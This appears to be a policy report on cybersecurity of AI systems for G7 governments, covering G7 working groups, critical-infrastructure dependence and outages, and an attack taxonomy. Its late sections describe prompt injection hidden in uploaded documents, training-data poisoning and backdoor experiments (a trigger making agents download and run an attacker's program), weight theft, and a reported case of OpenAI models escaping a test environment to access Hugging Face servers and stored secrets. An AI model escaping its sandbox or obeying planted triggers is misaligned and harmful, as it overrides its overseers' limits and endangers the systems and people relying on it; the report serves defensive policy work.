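# Cybersecurity of AI Systems as a Policy Priority for G7 Governments

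## The G7 and what AI cybersecurity covers

Cybersecurity of AI systems means protecting those systems, and the data and equipment connected to them, from people who try to steal from them, corrupt them or shut them down. Governments usually address this alongside attackers' use of AI against any target. The Group of Seven (G7), an informal group of large industrialised democracies, treats both as matters of national security and economic resilience. After the members' cybersecurity agencies met on 27 May 2026, ANSSI (2026), the French agency in the chair, linked fast-changing threats and new technologies to the resilience of the economy, particularly IT systems and critical infrastructure. Critical infrastructure means the services whose failure would seriously harm a country, such as power, water, finance, telecommunications and health care.

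### What the G7 is

The G7's members are Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. The leaders of six of them first met in 1975 at Rambouillet, France, after the oil crisis, and Canada joined a year later. The European Union has taken part since 1977, and the Presidents of the European Council and the European Commission represent it at every summit. It does not count as one of the seven and does not take a turn as chair (Malay Mail, 2026).

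The G7 is not based on a treaty. According to the French Foreign Ministry's *France's action in the G7* (2026), it has "no legal existence, permanent secretariat or official members". Each calendar year, one of the seven countries holds the presidency. That country hosts the leaders' summit, organises the meetings of ministers and experts, decides which outside countries to invite, and supplies the staff and money. It also sets the broad priorities (Banque de France, 2026). Italy held the presidency in 2024, Canada in 2025 and France in 2026; the United States follows in 2027. France divided its year into seven ministerial tracks: foreign affairs, development, trade, finance, digital, environment and home affairs. Almost 60 working groups do the detailed work.

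The rotating presidency makes the leaders' attention uneven. CCDCOE, a NATO-accredited cyber defence research centre in Estonia, counted how often the letters "cyber" occur in the leaders' summit declarations. It found 19 occurrences in 2016 under Japan, four in 2017 under Italy and one in 2018. Word counts are a crude measure, and the centre notes that working groups and ministers continued their work during this period. Still, the drop suggests why working groups tend to handle subjects that need years of steady work.

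G7 statements are not legally binding. The group has no formal powers and mainly coordinates policy and exchanges views, according to *G7-ledere lover tættere samarbejde om kunstig intelligens* (2026), an article in the Danish newspaper B.T. The U.S. Department of the Treasury likewise describes the G7's principles for responding to cyber incidents in finance as "non-binding, high-level" and says each jurisdiction can adapt them to its own markets and regulations. G7 statements gain legal force in a member country only if its government writes them into legislation or supervisory rules.

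Unlike the G7, the European Union can pass laws that bind its member states. *Présidence française du G7 filière numérique* (2026), a press kit from the French economy ministry's Direction générale des Entreprises, calls the EU's AI law the first legally binding text in the world on AI governance. The G7's influence depends on what its members do after they meet, sometimes in other organisations. The French Foreign Ministry credits the G7 with creating the Financial Action Task Force, which sets international standards against money laundering, and counts the 2021 tax agreement at the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, among the G7's results.

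### Models, weights, training data and agents

An AI model is a program that gets most of its behaviour from training rather than from rules that a programmer wrote. Developers collect training data, such as text, computer code, images or business records. An automatic procedure runs the data through the model, compares the output with the desired one, and makes small changes to a very large set of numbers inside the model so that the next output comes closer. These numbers, called weights, settle after many repetitions.

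A model's weights are computer files, so a thief who copies them has the model without having paid to train it. The weights also depend on the training data, so anyone who can tamper with that data can change how the finished model behaves. The most valuable weights belong to frontier AI models, which are the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. A frontier model becomes an ordinary one after a year or two.

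A model on its own only turns an input into an output. An AI system is the model plus everything that makes it usable, including the software around it, the databases it draws on and the screen or telephone line through which people reach it. In an AI agent, the software also carries out commands that the model produces, such as searching a database, running a program or sending a payment. It feeds each result back to the model, which produces the next command, until the task is finished. A chatbot's wrong answer does harm only once a person acts on it, whereas an agent's error may directly cause a harmful action, such as a wrong payment.

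### The aims of cybersecurity, and how attackers defeat them

Specialists define cybersecurity by three aims, and all three carry over to AI.

| Aim | Meaning | An AI example of its failure |
|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality | Only authorised people can read the information | An intruder copies the weights of an unreleased model from its developer's servers |
| Integrity | Nobody changes data or systems without authorisation | A criminal slips false examples into the training data of a fraud detector, which then lets certain payments through |
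| Availability | The system works when its users need it | An attacker floods an electricity company's AI system with requests until it can no longer balance the load on the grid |

*NIST Publishes Preliminary Draft of Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence*, a post on the legal blog Inside Privacy, lists load balancing on power grids alongside first contacts with customers as uses of AI that organisations have to secure. One intrusion can defeat several security aims. An attacker who gains control of a server can read its files, alter them and switch the machine off.

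Attackers usually rely on a vulnerability, which is a flaw they can use. An exploit is the means of using it, often a short program or a specially built message, and a patch is the correction. The flaw is typically in the software from the day a programmer writes it, but it is harmless until somebody notices it. If the software's maker notices it first, the maker publishes a patch, which every organisation that runs the software has to install. If an attacker notices it first, the attacker may use an exploit before any patch exists.

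A flaw remains dangerous after the patch is published, because attackers can compare the old and patched versions of the software, work out where the flaw was, and build an exploit against everyone who has not yet installed the patch. Much of a defender's security therefore depends on how soon somebody finds a flaw, how soon the maker patches it, and how soon thousands of separate users install the patch.

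Models fit this scheme imperfectly. A programmer can usually find and rewrite the faulty lines in ordinary software, but a model's weights contain no such lines. A developer who learns that certain inputs make a model misbehave can train it further, filter its inputs and outputs, or limit what the surrounding system allows it to do. The developer may have to do all three and still not be sure that the weakness is gone.

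### Risks to AI, risks from AI and AI for defence

"AI cybersecurity" can refer to risks to AI (attacks on AI systems), risks from AI (attacks or damage that AI systems carry out or make easier), or AI for defence (the use of AI to protect computers of any kind). The *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a preliminary draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), divides the topic the same way, into "securing AI", protecting the enterprise from AI, and using AI to protect the enterprise.

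Take a bank that offers its customers an AI assistant. The assistant answers questions, looks up balances and can prepare transfers.

A fraudster might hide an instruction inside a document and upload it to a bank's AI assistant. If the model treats the hidden text as a command, it may disclose another customer's account details. This is a risk to AI that the bank and its supplier can reduce directly, for example by restricting which records the assistant can access.

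The same fraudster might instead use another AI model to imitate a bank employee's voice, then phone customers and persuade them to send money. That is a risk from AI, and even perfect security for the assistant would not prevent it. The bank may have no dealings with the company that made the other model. The remedy is better checks on unusual transfers or precautions by that model's developer.

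Finally, suppose the bank trains a model to recognise suspicious transfers and hold them. This is AI for defence, and it could stop the transfer in both cases.

The categories overlap, so NIST draws them as three intersecting circles. An attack on the bank's AI assistant is a risk to AI, but it also becomes a risk from AI if the hijacked assistant sends fraudulent messages to the bank's customers. The model that screens for suspicious transfers is also an AI system, and an attacker can try to poison its training data. Risks from AI can also arise without an attacker, such as when an agent malfunctions and moves money to the wrong accounts.

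G7 texts often discuss AI as a defensive tool, AI as a tool for attackers, and attacks on AI systems together. In September 2025 the G7 Cyber Expert Group (2025), a body of financial officials, issued a statement on artificial intelligence and cybersecurity. According to *G7 Cyber Experts Warn of Rising AI-Driven Risks to Global Finance*, a summary by the AI auditing company BABL AI, the group praised AI for detecting anomalies and blocking fraudulent messages. It warned of personalised deepfake scams, automated exploit development and malware that changes to avoid detection. It also described poisoned training data, leaks through public AI tools and "prompt injection", the technical name for instructions like those hidden in the fraudster's document.

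It makes sense to treat these subjects in one statement, since a single bank faces all of them. But combining them causes problems when a government has to act, because "address AI cyber risks" could mean ordering banks to test their assistants, demanding that AI developers restrict their models, or funding defensive tools. Each of these is directed at different organizations and needs its own measure of success.

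### The four G7 channels

Suppose criminals hijacked several banks' AI assistants at once, and investigators traced the attack to a foreign state. Financial supervisors would check whether payments still worked, cybersecurity agencies would look for the flaw, digital ministries would turn to the model's developer, and diplomats would have to deal with the state responsible. The G7 has a separate channel for each of these four groups of officials. The Japanese news editor 春夏冬 (2026) reproduces the list of channels in *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明 専門ハイレベルグループ設置も選択肢*. The list comes from a footnote to the chair's statement that followed the digital ministers' meeting of 20 October 2026.

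The oldest of the four is the Cyber Expert Group, which began in 2015 under Germany's presidency. Its members come from finance ministries, central banks, financial supervisors and the European Union. Germany is represented by its central bank (the Bundesbank), its finance ministry and its financial supervisor, BaFin. According to the Bundesbank's page *G7 Cyber Expert Group*, the group has a permanent mandate, usually meets five times a year and reports to the G7 finance ministers and central bank governors. The Bank of England and the US Treasury have chaired it together and provided its secretariat from the beginning. These arrangements give the group a continuity that the G7 as a whole lacks. Under the French presidency, it belongs to the finance track.

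The Ise-Shima Cyber Group is named after the Japanese summit of May 2016 at which G7 leaders decided to create it. It first met on 14 October that year, chaired by Japan's ambassador for cyber policy. The delegations discussed how to promote international law, norms of state behaviour, confidence-building measures and help for countries with weaker defences, according to the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan's *G7 Ise-Shima Cyber Group (ISCG)*. These subjects are diplomatic, which fits the group's place in the G7. It published a chair's report at the foreign ministers' meeting in Toronto (G7 Ise-Shima Cyber Group, 2018), and in 2026 it sits in the foreign affairs track.

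The Digital and Technology Working Group prepares the meetings of digital ministers, and its founding is harder to date. In April 2016, ministers for information and communications technology met in Takamatsu, Japan, for the first time in about 20 years. By April 2021 they were meeting as the G7 Digital and Technology Ministers. The working group appears by name in the records of Italy's 2024 presidency in *G7/8 Digital Ministers Meetings*, a list kept by the University of Toronto's G7 Information Centre. None of these is the working group's founding date, though they show when the ministers' meetings took shape.

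Its work that year included AI in the public sector and the code of conduct of the Hiroshima AI Process, the G7's voluntary framework for developers of advanced AI (IEU Monitoring, 2024). In 2026, officials from the digital ministries held four rounds of talks between February and May, one online and three in Paris, before their ministers met on 29 May. The ministers' posts differ considerably by country. The Direction générale des Entreprises listed Germany's minister for digitalisation, the US president's science adviser and a vice-president of the European Commission among the participants.

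The G7's national cybersecurity agencies had no group of their own until Italy proposed the Cybersecurity Working Group, which first met in Rome in May 2024, according to *The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group* by ANSSI, the French agency. Its members are the heads of the agencies or officials in equivalent posts, according to the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Chairs’ statement on G7 Cybersecurity Working Group meeting* (2025). They exchange threat analyses and write common guidelines. Their subjects have included AI, the security of connected devices and the move to quantum-resistant encryption since the first two presidencies. The chair changes with the G7 presidency. ANSSI took over on 1 January 2026, and the United States is next.

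## Finding out what national infrastructure depends on

Officials in all four G7 groups need to know which services would stop if a given supplier, program or data centre failed, and how soon. The answer depends largely on software and contracts, so a list of power stations and reservoirs is not enough. Much of this information is also held outside government. The UK government (2019) noted in a summary of its sector plans that private companies own a significant part of Britain's critical infrastructure.

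### Why essential services need working computers

An electricity grid must match supply and demand second by second. Sensors at substations send readings to a control room, where software calculates what to change, and an operator's command opens or closes a switch a hundred kilometres away. Water companies run pumps, valves and chemical dosing in much the same way. Engineers call the computers that control physical equipment operational technology. It lets a small crew look after dozens of unstaffed sites. Going back to hand operation is therefore hard, because the company would need a person at every pump.

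Deliveries depend on computers because firms keep little stock. Under just-in-time logistics, a hospital or car factory orders supplies as it uses them. When the ordering system fails, goods may sit in a warehouse because nobody knows where to send them, and the hospital or factory can operate only as long as its stock lasts.

A card payment needs responses from the shop's bank, the card network and the customer's bank within seconds. Telephone networks consist largely of computers, which need electricity. Staff in hospitals and government offices log in through an electronic identity service, and citizens often use another to prove who they are. If either service fails, people can lose access to patient records or tax files even when the files are intact.

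Many of these organisations now rent computing from cloud providers instead of owning the machines they use. These providers run large data centres for thousands of customers. A big provider can usually afford better engineers and more spare equipment than a single hospital. But when a provider fails, customers with no other connection to each other may lose their systems at the same time.

### How one failure reaches other sectors

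Some failures spread from one service to others that depend on it. Mobile phone masts have backup batteries that last only a limited time after a power cut. Once the batteries run out, the electricity company's own repair crews may lose phone service, which would keep the power off longer.

The failure of a shared supplier can disrupt sectors that buy nothing from each other. In a factsheet on its plans for critical suppliers, the UK government describes a hypothetical ransomware attack on one technology company, in which criminals lock the company's computers and demand payment. The attack disrupts rail ticketing and delays prescription orders for thousands of people. Someone who studied only railways or only pharmacies would not have expected both to fail together.

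Services that survive the first failure can then fail from the extra demand. When a banking app stops working, its customers all ring the call centre, and a second data centre that takes over from the first may run out of capacity. Damage can also spread financially, because a manufacturer that stops buying can push healthy suppliers towards bankruptcy even if their own computers still work.

### Mapping the dependence

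Britain has a written procedure, the Criticalities Process, for tracing these links. The *Criticalities and CNI Knowledge Base Industry Flyer* from the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) sets it out in five steps. The right-hand column below applies them to drinking water as an illustration.

| Step | What officials do | Drinking water |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Map the essential functions | Supplying a city with safe water |
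| 2 | Determine the systems that provide them | Treatment works, pumps, control room |
| 3 | Assess the impact within the sector | How many households lose water if the pumps stop |
| 4 | Identify supporting systems, organisations and relationships | Electricity, telephone lines, the maker of the pump controllers, the cloud provider that hosts the billing records |
| 5 | Assess the impact on other sectors | Hospitals, fire services, data centres that use water for cooling |

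The ministry responsible for each sector collects the data in a common format. The data go into a shared database, the CNI (critical national infrastructure) Knowledge Base, which officials can view as a map or as a network. If the water and energy ministries both record the same supplier, it appears as one point with lines to both. Only officials with security clearance can use the database, which is understandable because an attacker could use it to choose targets. The minister Dan Jarvis told Parliament in October 2025 that the roll-out across government was complete and that departments were already using the database (Jarvis (2025), in *National Security*, a written answer). His answer does not show how far down the supply chain the data reach, and a company that knows its own contractors often does not know their contractors.

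For each dependence, officials also need to estimate how long the service can continue without it. This depends on limits such as generator fuel, chemical stocks and the number of staff who can work on paper. They then need to compare the estimate with the repair time. If a hospital can work for eight hours without a system that takes 38 hours to restore, it will have neither the system nor a fallback for 30 hours. Repair times are easy to underestimate. Google Cloud (2026) reported that a three-millisecond voltage drop at a Dutch data centre in July 2026 led to interruptions of 14 hours and 55 minutes.

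The European Union has made part of this work compulsory. Its *CER directive* (2022), on the resilience of critical entities, required each member state to identify its critical organisations in eleven sectors by 17 July 2026. An organisation qualifies if it provides an essential service, it operates and has its critical infrastructure in that country, and an incident would seriously disrupt the service. Progress has been uneven, even inside the G7. Agence Europe reported that in April 2026 the European Commission took France and six other states to court for still not having written the directive into national law, which was due in October 2024.

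Under the location test, a country cannot list a supplier whose machines are abroad, even if the country depends on it. Financial regulators have gone further by designating individual suppliers. The EU designated 19 technology firms as critical to finance in November 2025, and British and European regulators then agreed to coordinate their oversight, according to Insurance Journal's *UK Regulators Agree Deal to Coordinate With EU* (2026). Britain designated Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle on 13 July 2026. Regulators can now demand information from these four companies, assess their resilience and enforce rules on them, according to the UK government's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers*. These powers cover only services to the financial sector, so they do not apply to services that the same data centre provides to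 a hospital or a court.

A bill before the British Parliament would close some of that gap by extending cybersecurity duties to data centres, companies that manage other organisations' IT, and designated critical suppliers (Shelby, 2026, *The UK Cyber Security and Resilience Bill*). The law firm DAC Beachcroft gives the main threshold for data centres as one megawatt of computing equipment, or ten megawatts if a company runs the centre only for itself. Regulators could also act together on a supplier that serves both water and energy companies. Compliance Hub (2026), a compliance website, expects the main duties around 2028. In June 2026 the House of Commons voted 255 to 77 against requiring the government to publish a strategy on reliance on foreign technology, according to Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*.

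### Ten operators and one supplier

Finding shared suppliers matters because they change the odds of a disaster without changing any single operator's odds of failure. Suppose ten electricity companies each have a 1% chance of a serious failure in a given year. If each has its own supplier and fails only when that supplier does, and the suppliers fail independently, the chance that all ten companies fail in the same year is 0.01¹⁰ = 10⁻²⁰, or once in 100 billion billion years on average.

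If all ten use one supplier that also has a 1% chance of failing each year, the chance that they all fail together is 1%, or once in a century on average.

| Arrangement | Any one company fails | At least one fails | All ten fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten independent suppliers | 1% | 9.6% | 10⁻²⁰ |
| One shared supplier | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Separate suppliers with a 0.1% common cause | 1% | 8.7% | 0.1% |

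Each company has the same risk in every row, so none has a reason of its own to object to the shared supplier. For the country as a whole, sharing even lowers the chance that at least one company fails in a given year, from 9.6% to 1%. But all the companies could then fail at once, when no neighbour would have power or repair crews to spare.

The last row is probably the most realistic. The companies have different suppliers, but each year there is a 0.1% chance that something stops all of them, such as a flaw in a program that every supplier uses. This raises the yearly chance of total failure from practically zero to 0.1%.

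Multiplying the probabilities is correct only if one failure does not make the others more likely. The calculation therefore omits shared software, power lines and contractors, and the overload when one provider's customers move to the next. It also omits deliberate attacks. An attacker with an exploit for a widely used product can try it on all ten companies in one night, and will prefer to target the product that most of them use.

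Google's London outage of 20 October 2026 shows how independence disappears in practice. The data centre had two electricity feeds, batteries, diesel generators and a pair of controllers to start them. Google Cloud (2026) published a detailed account of what went wrong:

1. Workers had disconnected feed B for repairs, so feed A carried the whole load. At 06:53 an underground cable fault outside the site cut feed A.
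2. The batteries took over. They hold for about five minutes, long enough for the generators to start.
3. The generators did not start. The controllers measured the voltage on feed B at a point before the open switch, and so registered a healthy supply that could not reach the building. The backup controller ran the same logic as the main one and made the same mistake.
4. Staff tried to switch the load remotely, but the control system blocked the command because of the same false reading. They then moved the site to a standby supply, but the batteries ran out during the changeover, and at 07:00 the servers lost power.
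5. Customers' systems switched over to two neighbouring groups of data centres, as Google had intended. The sudden demand overloaded them, and customers who had nothing in the failed building also had errors and delays.

Power was back in the data halls by 08:20, but most services did not recover until 13:08 because engineers first had to check that the storage disks had not lost data. The outage disrupted card payments and cash withdrawals at the digital bank Revolut, and users reported trouble at Lloyds, HSBC and the National Health Service, according to *Google Cloud outage in UK eases after impacting digital banks*, a Reuters report published by KSL. *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026* (Haranas, 2026) also lists courts and hospitals among those affected. *Google Cloud outage hits UK banks* (Associated Press, 2026) notes that apps in other countries could also fail if they relied on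 the London machines.

### What failures have cost

The best-known case began on 19 July 2024, when the American security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update for its program, which runs deep inside Windows to watch for intruders. The update crashed 8.5 million computers, less than 1% of all Windows devices, according to *The worst IT catastrophe ever hit less than 1% of all Microsoft Windows devices* (Doan and Day, 2024). A count of machines is a poor measure of dependence because large organisations buy this kind of protection for the computers they most need. *Recent CrowdStrike outage* (Nadeau) lists airlines, police departments, banks, hospitals and emergency call centres among those affected.

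Parametrix, a company that insures against technology failures, estimated that the CrowdStrike outage cost the 500 largest US companies $5.4 billion, not counting Microsoft. Axios' *Fortune 500 lost an estimated $5.4B in CrowdStrike outage* (2024) reported that one in four had a disruption, including all the airlines and about three-quarters of the top health care companies and banks. Health care lost the most, at $1.94 billion. Neowin reported that Parametrix's chief executive thought the worldwide total could reach $15 billion, of which insurance would cover $1.5 to $3 billion. According to Yeni Şafak (2024), industries that relied on computers on their own premises suffered more than those in the cloud, so leaving the cloud would not have solved the problem.

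Losses from the 2025 attack on the British carmaker Jaguar Land Rover spread by a different route. Production stopped for five weeks from 1 September. The Cyber Monitoring Centre, a British non-profit that rates cyber incidents, put the cost to the country at £1.9 billion and counted about 5,000 affected businesses (*Jaguar Land Rover hack is costliest cyber attack in UK history* (2025)). The technology site ITPro reported that the estimate ranged from £1.6 to £2.1 billion, excluding any ransom. The attackers targeted only Jaguar Land Rover, as the NFDA, a car dealers' association, noted, and the company bears over half the cost. The rest fell on suppliers, dealers and others whose own security, however good, could not have prevented their losses.

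Carmaking is not an essential service, so a map that starts from water, power and hospitals would probably leave out the carmaker. The centre nevertheless classed the attack as a "systemic event", at level three of five. Governments that care about economic resilience may need to add a few very large buyers to their lists.

A more recent failure reached further but apparently did much less harm. On 12 November 2026 Microsoft's email service failed in more than 70 countries. Severe disruption lasted about 18 hours and the whole event about 38. Microsoft traced it to a technical problem during a network upgrade and found no attack. Sellers (2026) reported in *Hospitals, airlines and governments hit by Microsoft outage* that sheriffs' offices, courts, state agencies and hospitals lost their email. Yet CyberCube, which models cyber risk for insurers, expects insured losses below $100 million,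 with an upper limit of $350 million. The broker Acrisure's estimate goes as high as $700 million, according to Howard (2026) in *Insurance Loss Estimates for Microsoft Outage Range From $100M to $700M*.

These sums are not directly comparable with the others because insured losses are only part of the total. Many policies pay only after a waiting period of eight to 12 hours, and only if they cover accidental failures at a supplier. If insurance covers 10% to 20% of the damage, as Parametrix's chief executive expected in 2024, insured losses of $100 million to $700 million would imply a total of $0.5 billion to $7 billion. That range is too wide to show whether the outage caused more damage than CrowdStrike's.

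Most large cloud failures of 2026 came from software bugs, hardware limits and cooling problems, by Haranas's count. The notable exception came in March, when drone strikes during the war between Iran, the United States and Israel knocked out Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. A record made up mainly of accidents is useful for working out which services depend on which suppliers, but it is a weaker guide to how bad an attack could be, because attackers can time an outage to do the most damage.

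### AI as a new shared supplier

AI is being adopted across several parts of national infrastructure at once. Grid operators use it to forecast demand and the output of wind and solar plants. Operators of industrial control systems use it to recommend settings or predict when a pump is about to fail, and cybersecurity agencies from several countries have issued joint guidance on this use. Banks use AI to identify suspicious payments, and companies of every kind use it to answer customers.

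*Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, found that 75% of firms already used AI, up from 58% in 2022. The survey covered 118 firms, which saw the greatest benefits in data analysis, combating fraud and money laundering, and cybersecurity, according to Financial Reporter's *75% of financial services firms using AI*. Foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots, made up only 17% of the uses. The figures are two years old, a long time in this field, and the Bank of England planned a new edition for 2026.

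The figures on suppliers matter more for mapping dependence. Outside companies provided a third of the AI uses, twice the share in 2022. The three cloud providers that firms named most often accounted for 73% of all mentions of cloud providers, and the top three model providers accounted for 44% in their category, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin's (2024) summary of the results. These shares do not measure how much work each provider does or whether a bank could manage without it. Still, the cloud figure shows the kind of concentration that a map of shared failure points is meant to identify, and the model figure was already heading in the same direction.

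The cloud and model layers also overlap. Google and Microsoft sell both cloud services and AI models, and AI developers rent much of their computing from cloud providers. A bank that buys fraud detection from one vendor and a chatbot from another may depend on the same model for both, or on different models in the same data centre. AI companies also have their own outages. Haranas's list for 2026 includes several outages of Anthropic's Claude in August and one of Google's Gemini. Customers can also lose access while every machine is running, as happened with some US models in June 2026.

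A fault in a shared AI model is harder to notice than a failure in a shared data centre, because the model keeps giving answers. If an update makes the model worse, or a particular input can mislead it, every customer gets the same wrong answers. Ten banks using the same fraud detector would let the same fraud through. Finextra's *AI adoption in UK FS sector grows but understanding lags* reports that nearly half of the firms using AI in the 2024 survey had only a "partial understanding" of it, so they may be slow to notice such faults.

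A Bank of England forum with industry is studying concentration among model providers. In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee called for the major AI and cloud providers to be designated as critical third parties by the end of the year, according to Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties*. The four companies named in July were listed as cloud and technology providers, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was among them.

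### When people can manage without

The November email failure is the best evidence against treating every shared supplier as a potential catastrophe. At least hundreds of thousands of people lost a tool they use all day, but most found another way to communicate. CyberCube said in Actuarial Post's *Less than $100m estimated losses from Microsoft outage* that email is not part of the critical path of most businesses' transactions. Similarly, when Royal Mail had trouble with its online services in October, it kept delivering letters and parcels.

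By the same reasoning, AI is less alarming for now, because many AI uses sit on top of an older method that still works. Grid engineers can return to their previous forecasting model, a bank can apply fixed rules and hold more payments for checking, and callers can wait for a person. Losing the AI provider for a day would then cause expense and delays, but the service would continue. The argument is weaker where a company no longer has the older method or the people who knew how to use it. It hardly applies to a system that has to act within seconds, because nobody can take over in time.

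Workarounds also carry risks. Sellers suggests that the bigger danger for insurers in November may be what staff did to keep working. A nurse who sends patient details from a private account keeps the ward running but takes the data outside the hospital's protection.

A fallback is also of little use if it depends on whatever has just failed. *Revolut and the Google Cloud outage* (Neely, 2026) reports that the digital bank Monzo has built a completely separate backup bank for this reason. Google had backups at every level in London, but they did not work, and staff on site had five minutes to discover this. Google has since rewritten the emergency procedure to include starting the generators by hand, and staff at the site now practise it twice every shift.

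## Identifying how AI systems can be attacked

Once a government knows which AI systems its essential services depend on, it has to work out what an attacker could do to each system. That depends largely on which part of the system the attacker can reach, from the training data to the emails that a deployed assistant reads.

The current NIST taxonomy of attacks, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), uses the same idea. It distinguishes four kinds of access to generative AI, which produces text, images or code.

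| What the attacker controls | Main attacks | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| Part of the training data | Data poisoning | Training |
| The model itself | Planting a backdoor, removing safety training | Training and distribution |
| Documents or web pages that the system reads | Indirect prompt injection | Use |
| Only the attacker's own questions | Extracting data, hidden instructions or facts about the model; getting round its restrictions | Use |

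The taxonomy also lists four attacker goals. Three are to compromise availability, integrity or confidentiality. The fourth, "misuse enablement", is to get around the developer's restrictions, for example to obtain help with a crime.

NIST separately covers predictive AI, which classifies or forecasts and still made up most industrial AI in early 2025. These systems are typically vulnerable to evasion, in which small changes to an input produce a wrong result. Researchers have altered stop signs so that image recognition classified them as speed limit signs. The attacker does not need to break into the system, because evasion changes only what the camera or fraud detector receives.

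### Poisoned training data

Developers train language models on enormous collections of text gathered automatically from the public web, so anyone who publishes a page may be supplying training data. An attacker can plant a backdoor by publishing many documents that link a chosen phrase, the trigger, to a certain behaviour. Training builds this link into the model's weights. The finished model works normally until the trigger appears, so ordinary tests are unlikely to reveal the backdoor.

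Some datasets are lists of web addresses, and an attacker can buy some of the listed domains and replace their content. Vassilev and colleagues recommend that publishers provide a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes whenever the file changes. A hash reveals later tampering, but not poisoning that happened before the publisher collected the page. A firewall does not block the poisoned text, because the developer downloads it deliberately. The remaining defense is to filter the data, which requires finding a few hundred bad documents among billions.

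### The 250-document experiment

Earlier studies assumed that an attacker had to control a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%, which would make large models hard to poison because they train on so much text. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. The work was a collaboration between the AI developer Anthropic, the UK government's AI Security Institute, and the Alan Turing Institute, a British research institute.

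The team trained 72 models from scratch, in four sizes from 600 million to 13 billion weights. In the main comparison, each model received about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) of training text per weight. To make the models produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared in their input, the researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training data. Each document consisted of a piece of ordinary text, the trigger, and several hundred random tokens, in that order.

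The team had the models continue 300 passages with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of the results, which measures how improbable the words are. It counted a rise of more than 50 as a success. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250 it raised perplexity by more than 200 at every model size. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The largest model trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this did not protect it.

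The number of poisoned documents therefore mattered far more than their share of the data. The same pattern appeared in smaller experiments with a backdoor that switched the output from English to German. It also appeared when the team poisoned the data for fine-tuning, a later and much smaller round of training, to make models comply with dangerous requests. Fine-tuning data would be harder for an outsider to reach than the public web.

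The study does not show that 250 web pages could plant a harmful behaviour in a commercial model. Producing gibberish is an easy behaviour to teach, and Anthropic notes in its account of the work that earlier research found it harder to backdoor computer code or bypass safety training. Commercial models also go through post-training, in which developers use selected examples to turn the raw model into a useful assistant. Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors would survive realistic post-training, and further clean training weakened the language-switching backdoor. Frontier models may also behave differently from a model with 13 billion weights. Anthropic adds that an attacker's main difficulty is getting documents into the training data, since an attacker who could guarantee that one page was included could simply make it longer.

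A later experiment, *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), addressed the first two gaps. The researchers built agents that run commands on a computer. They poisoned the initial training text with ordinary-looking prose that linked a trigger to a command to download and run an attacker's program, and kept all later training data clean.

The backdoor survived. In the largest model (4 billion weights), the agent issued the harmful command at least once in 32 tries on 92.7% of prompts when the trigger was an ordinary-looking folder name, compared with 10.5% when it was a rare string of characters. The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on tests of ability.

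These results required poisoning 0.1% of the text, or roughly 500,000 documents. With only 2,500 poisoned documents and the rare trigger, the agent issued the command on 1.4% of prompts. Those documents were short, totalling about 500,000 tokens, close to the 420,000 that reliably produced gibberish in the earlier study. The two set-ups differ, and the 1.4% comes from a single training run, but the comparison suggests that a harmful action is much harder to plant than gibberish. However, the attack became more successful with each increase in model size, and Hu and colleagues could not afford to test it at frontier scale.

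### Tampered software and model files

Most organisations rent or download a large model instead of training their own, then add software from other suppliers. An attacker can publish a model with a backdoor in it, alter a file on a supplier's server, or insert malicious code into a widely used program.

Ordinary security tools catch some of this. Some model file formats can carry code that runs when a user opens the file, and a scanner can look for it. But a scanner cannot detect a backdoor in the weights, which are only numbers. Further training may not remove the backdoor. Vassilev and colleagues cite research in which backdoors persisted after customers adapted a model to their own use. A record of components helps an organisation locate a bad file only after somebody has discovered that the file is bad.

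Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and datasets and one of the central points of this supply chain, was breached in July 2026. OpenAI disclosed that two of its own models had broken out of a testing environment and accessed Hugging Face's servers, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says AI Agent Hacked Startup Platform During Testing*. O'Brien (2026), in *OpenAI blames hacking event on its AI models going rogue*, reported for the Associated Press that OpenAI called it an "unprecedented cyber incident" and was still investigating on 22 July. The models ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and reached hundreds of stored secrets in OpenAI's own systems, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI's Models Were Already Breaking Rules* (2026).

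Stored secrets are typically passwords and digital keys. For supply-chain security, the most important detail is where the intruder got in, because an attacker who could alter the files on such a platform could reach everyone who downloads them. Running code on a server does not by itself allow this, since the server may not have permission to change those files. The case is therefore strong evidence that intruders can enter a shared supplier, but much weaker evidence that tampered models can reach customers.

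### Theft of the weights

Every machine that runs a model needs a copy of at least part of its weights. Encryption protects the files in storage, but in most systems the machine has to decrypt them to run the model. Some employees and programs therefore need access. An attacker can steal a key from one of them, bribe an employee, or exploit a flaw in the server software.

The size of a model's weight files helps the defender. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes. A thief could copy that much data in about 27 minutes over a connection of ten gigabits per second. If the developer limits outgoing traffic to ten megabits per second, the same theft takes more than 18 days and is easier to notice.

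A developer cannot undo the theft of a model the way it can patch a software flaw. The thief can run the model where the developer cannot monitor it, and can train it further to remove its refusals. Changing every password after the theft protects future models but does nothing about the stolen one.

### What an ordinary user can extract

Some attacks require only a user account. Vassilev and colleagues report that researchers have used carefully designed questions to work out commercial models' previously unknown dimensions and one layer of their weights, though this is far from a complete copy. A competitor can also copy some of a model's abilities without taking its files, by collecting the model's answers and training another model to imitate them.

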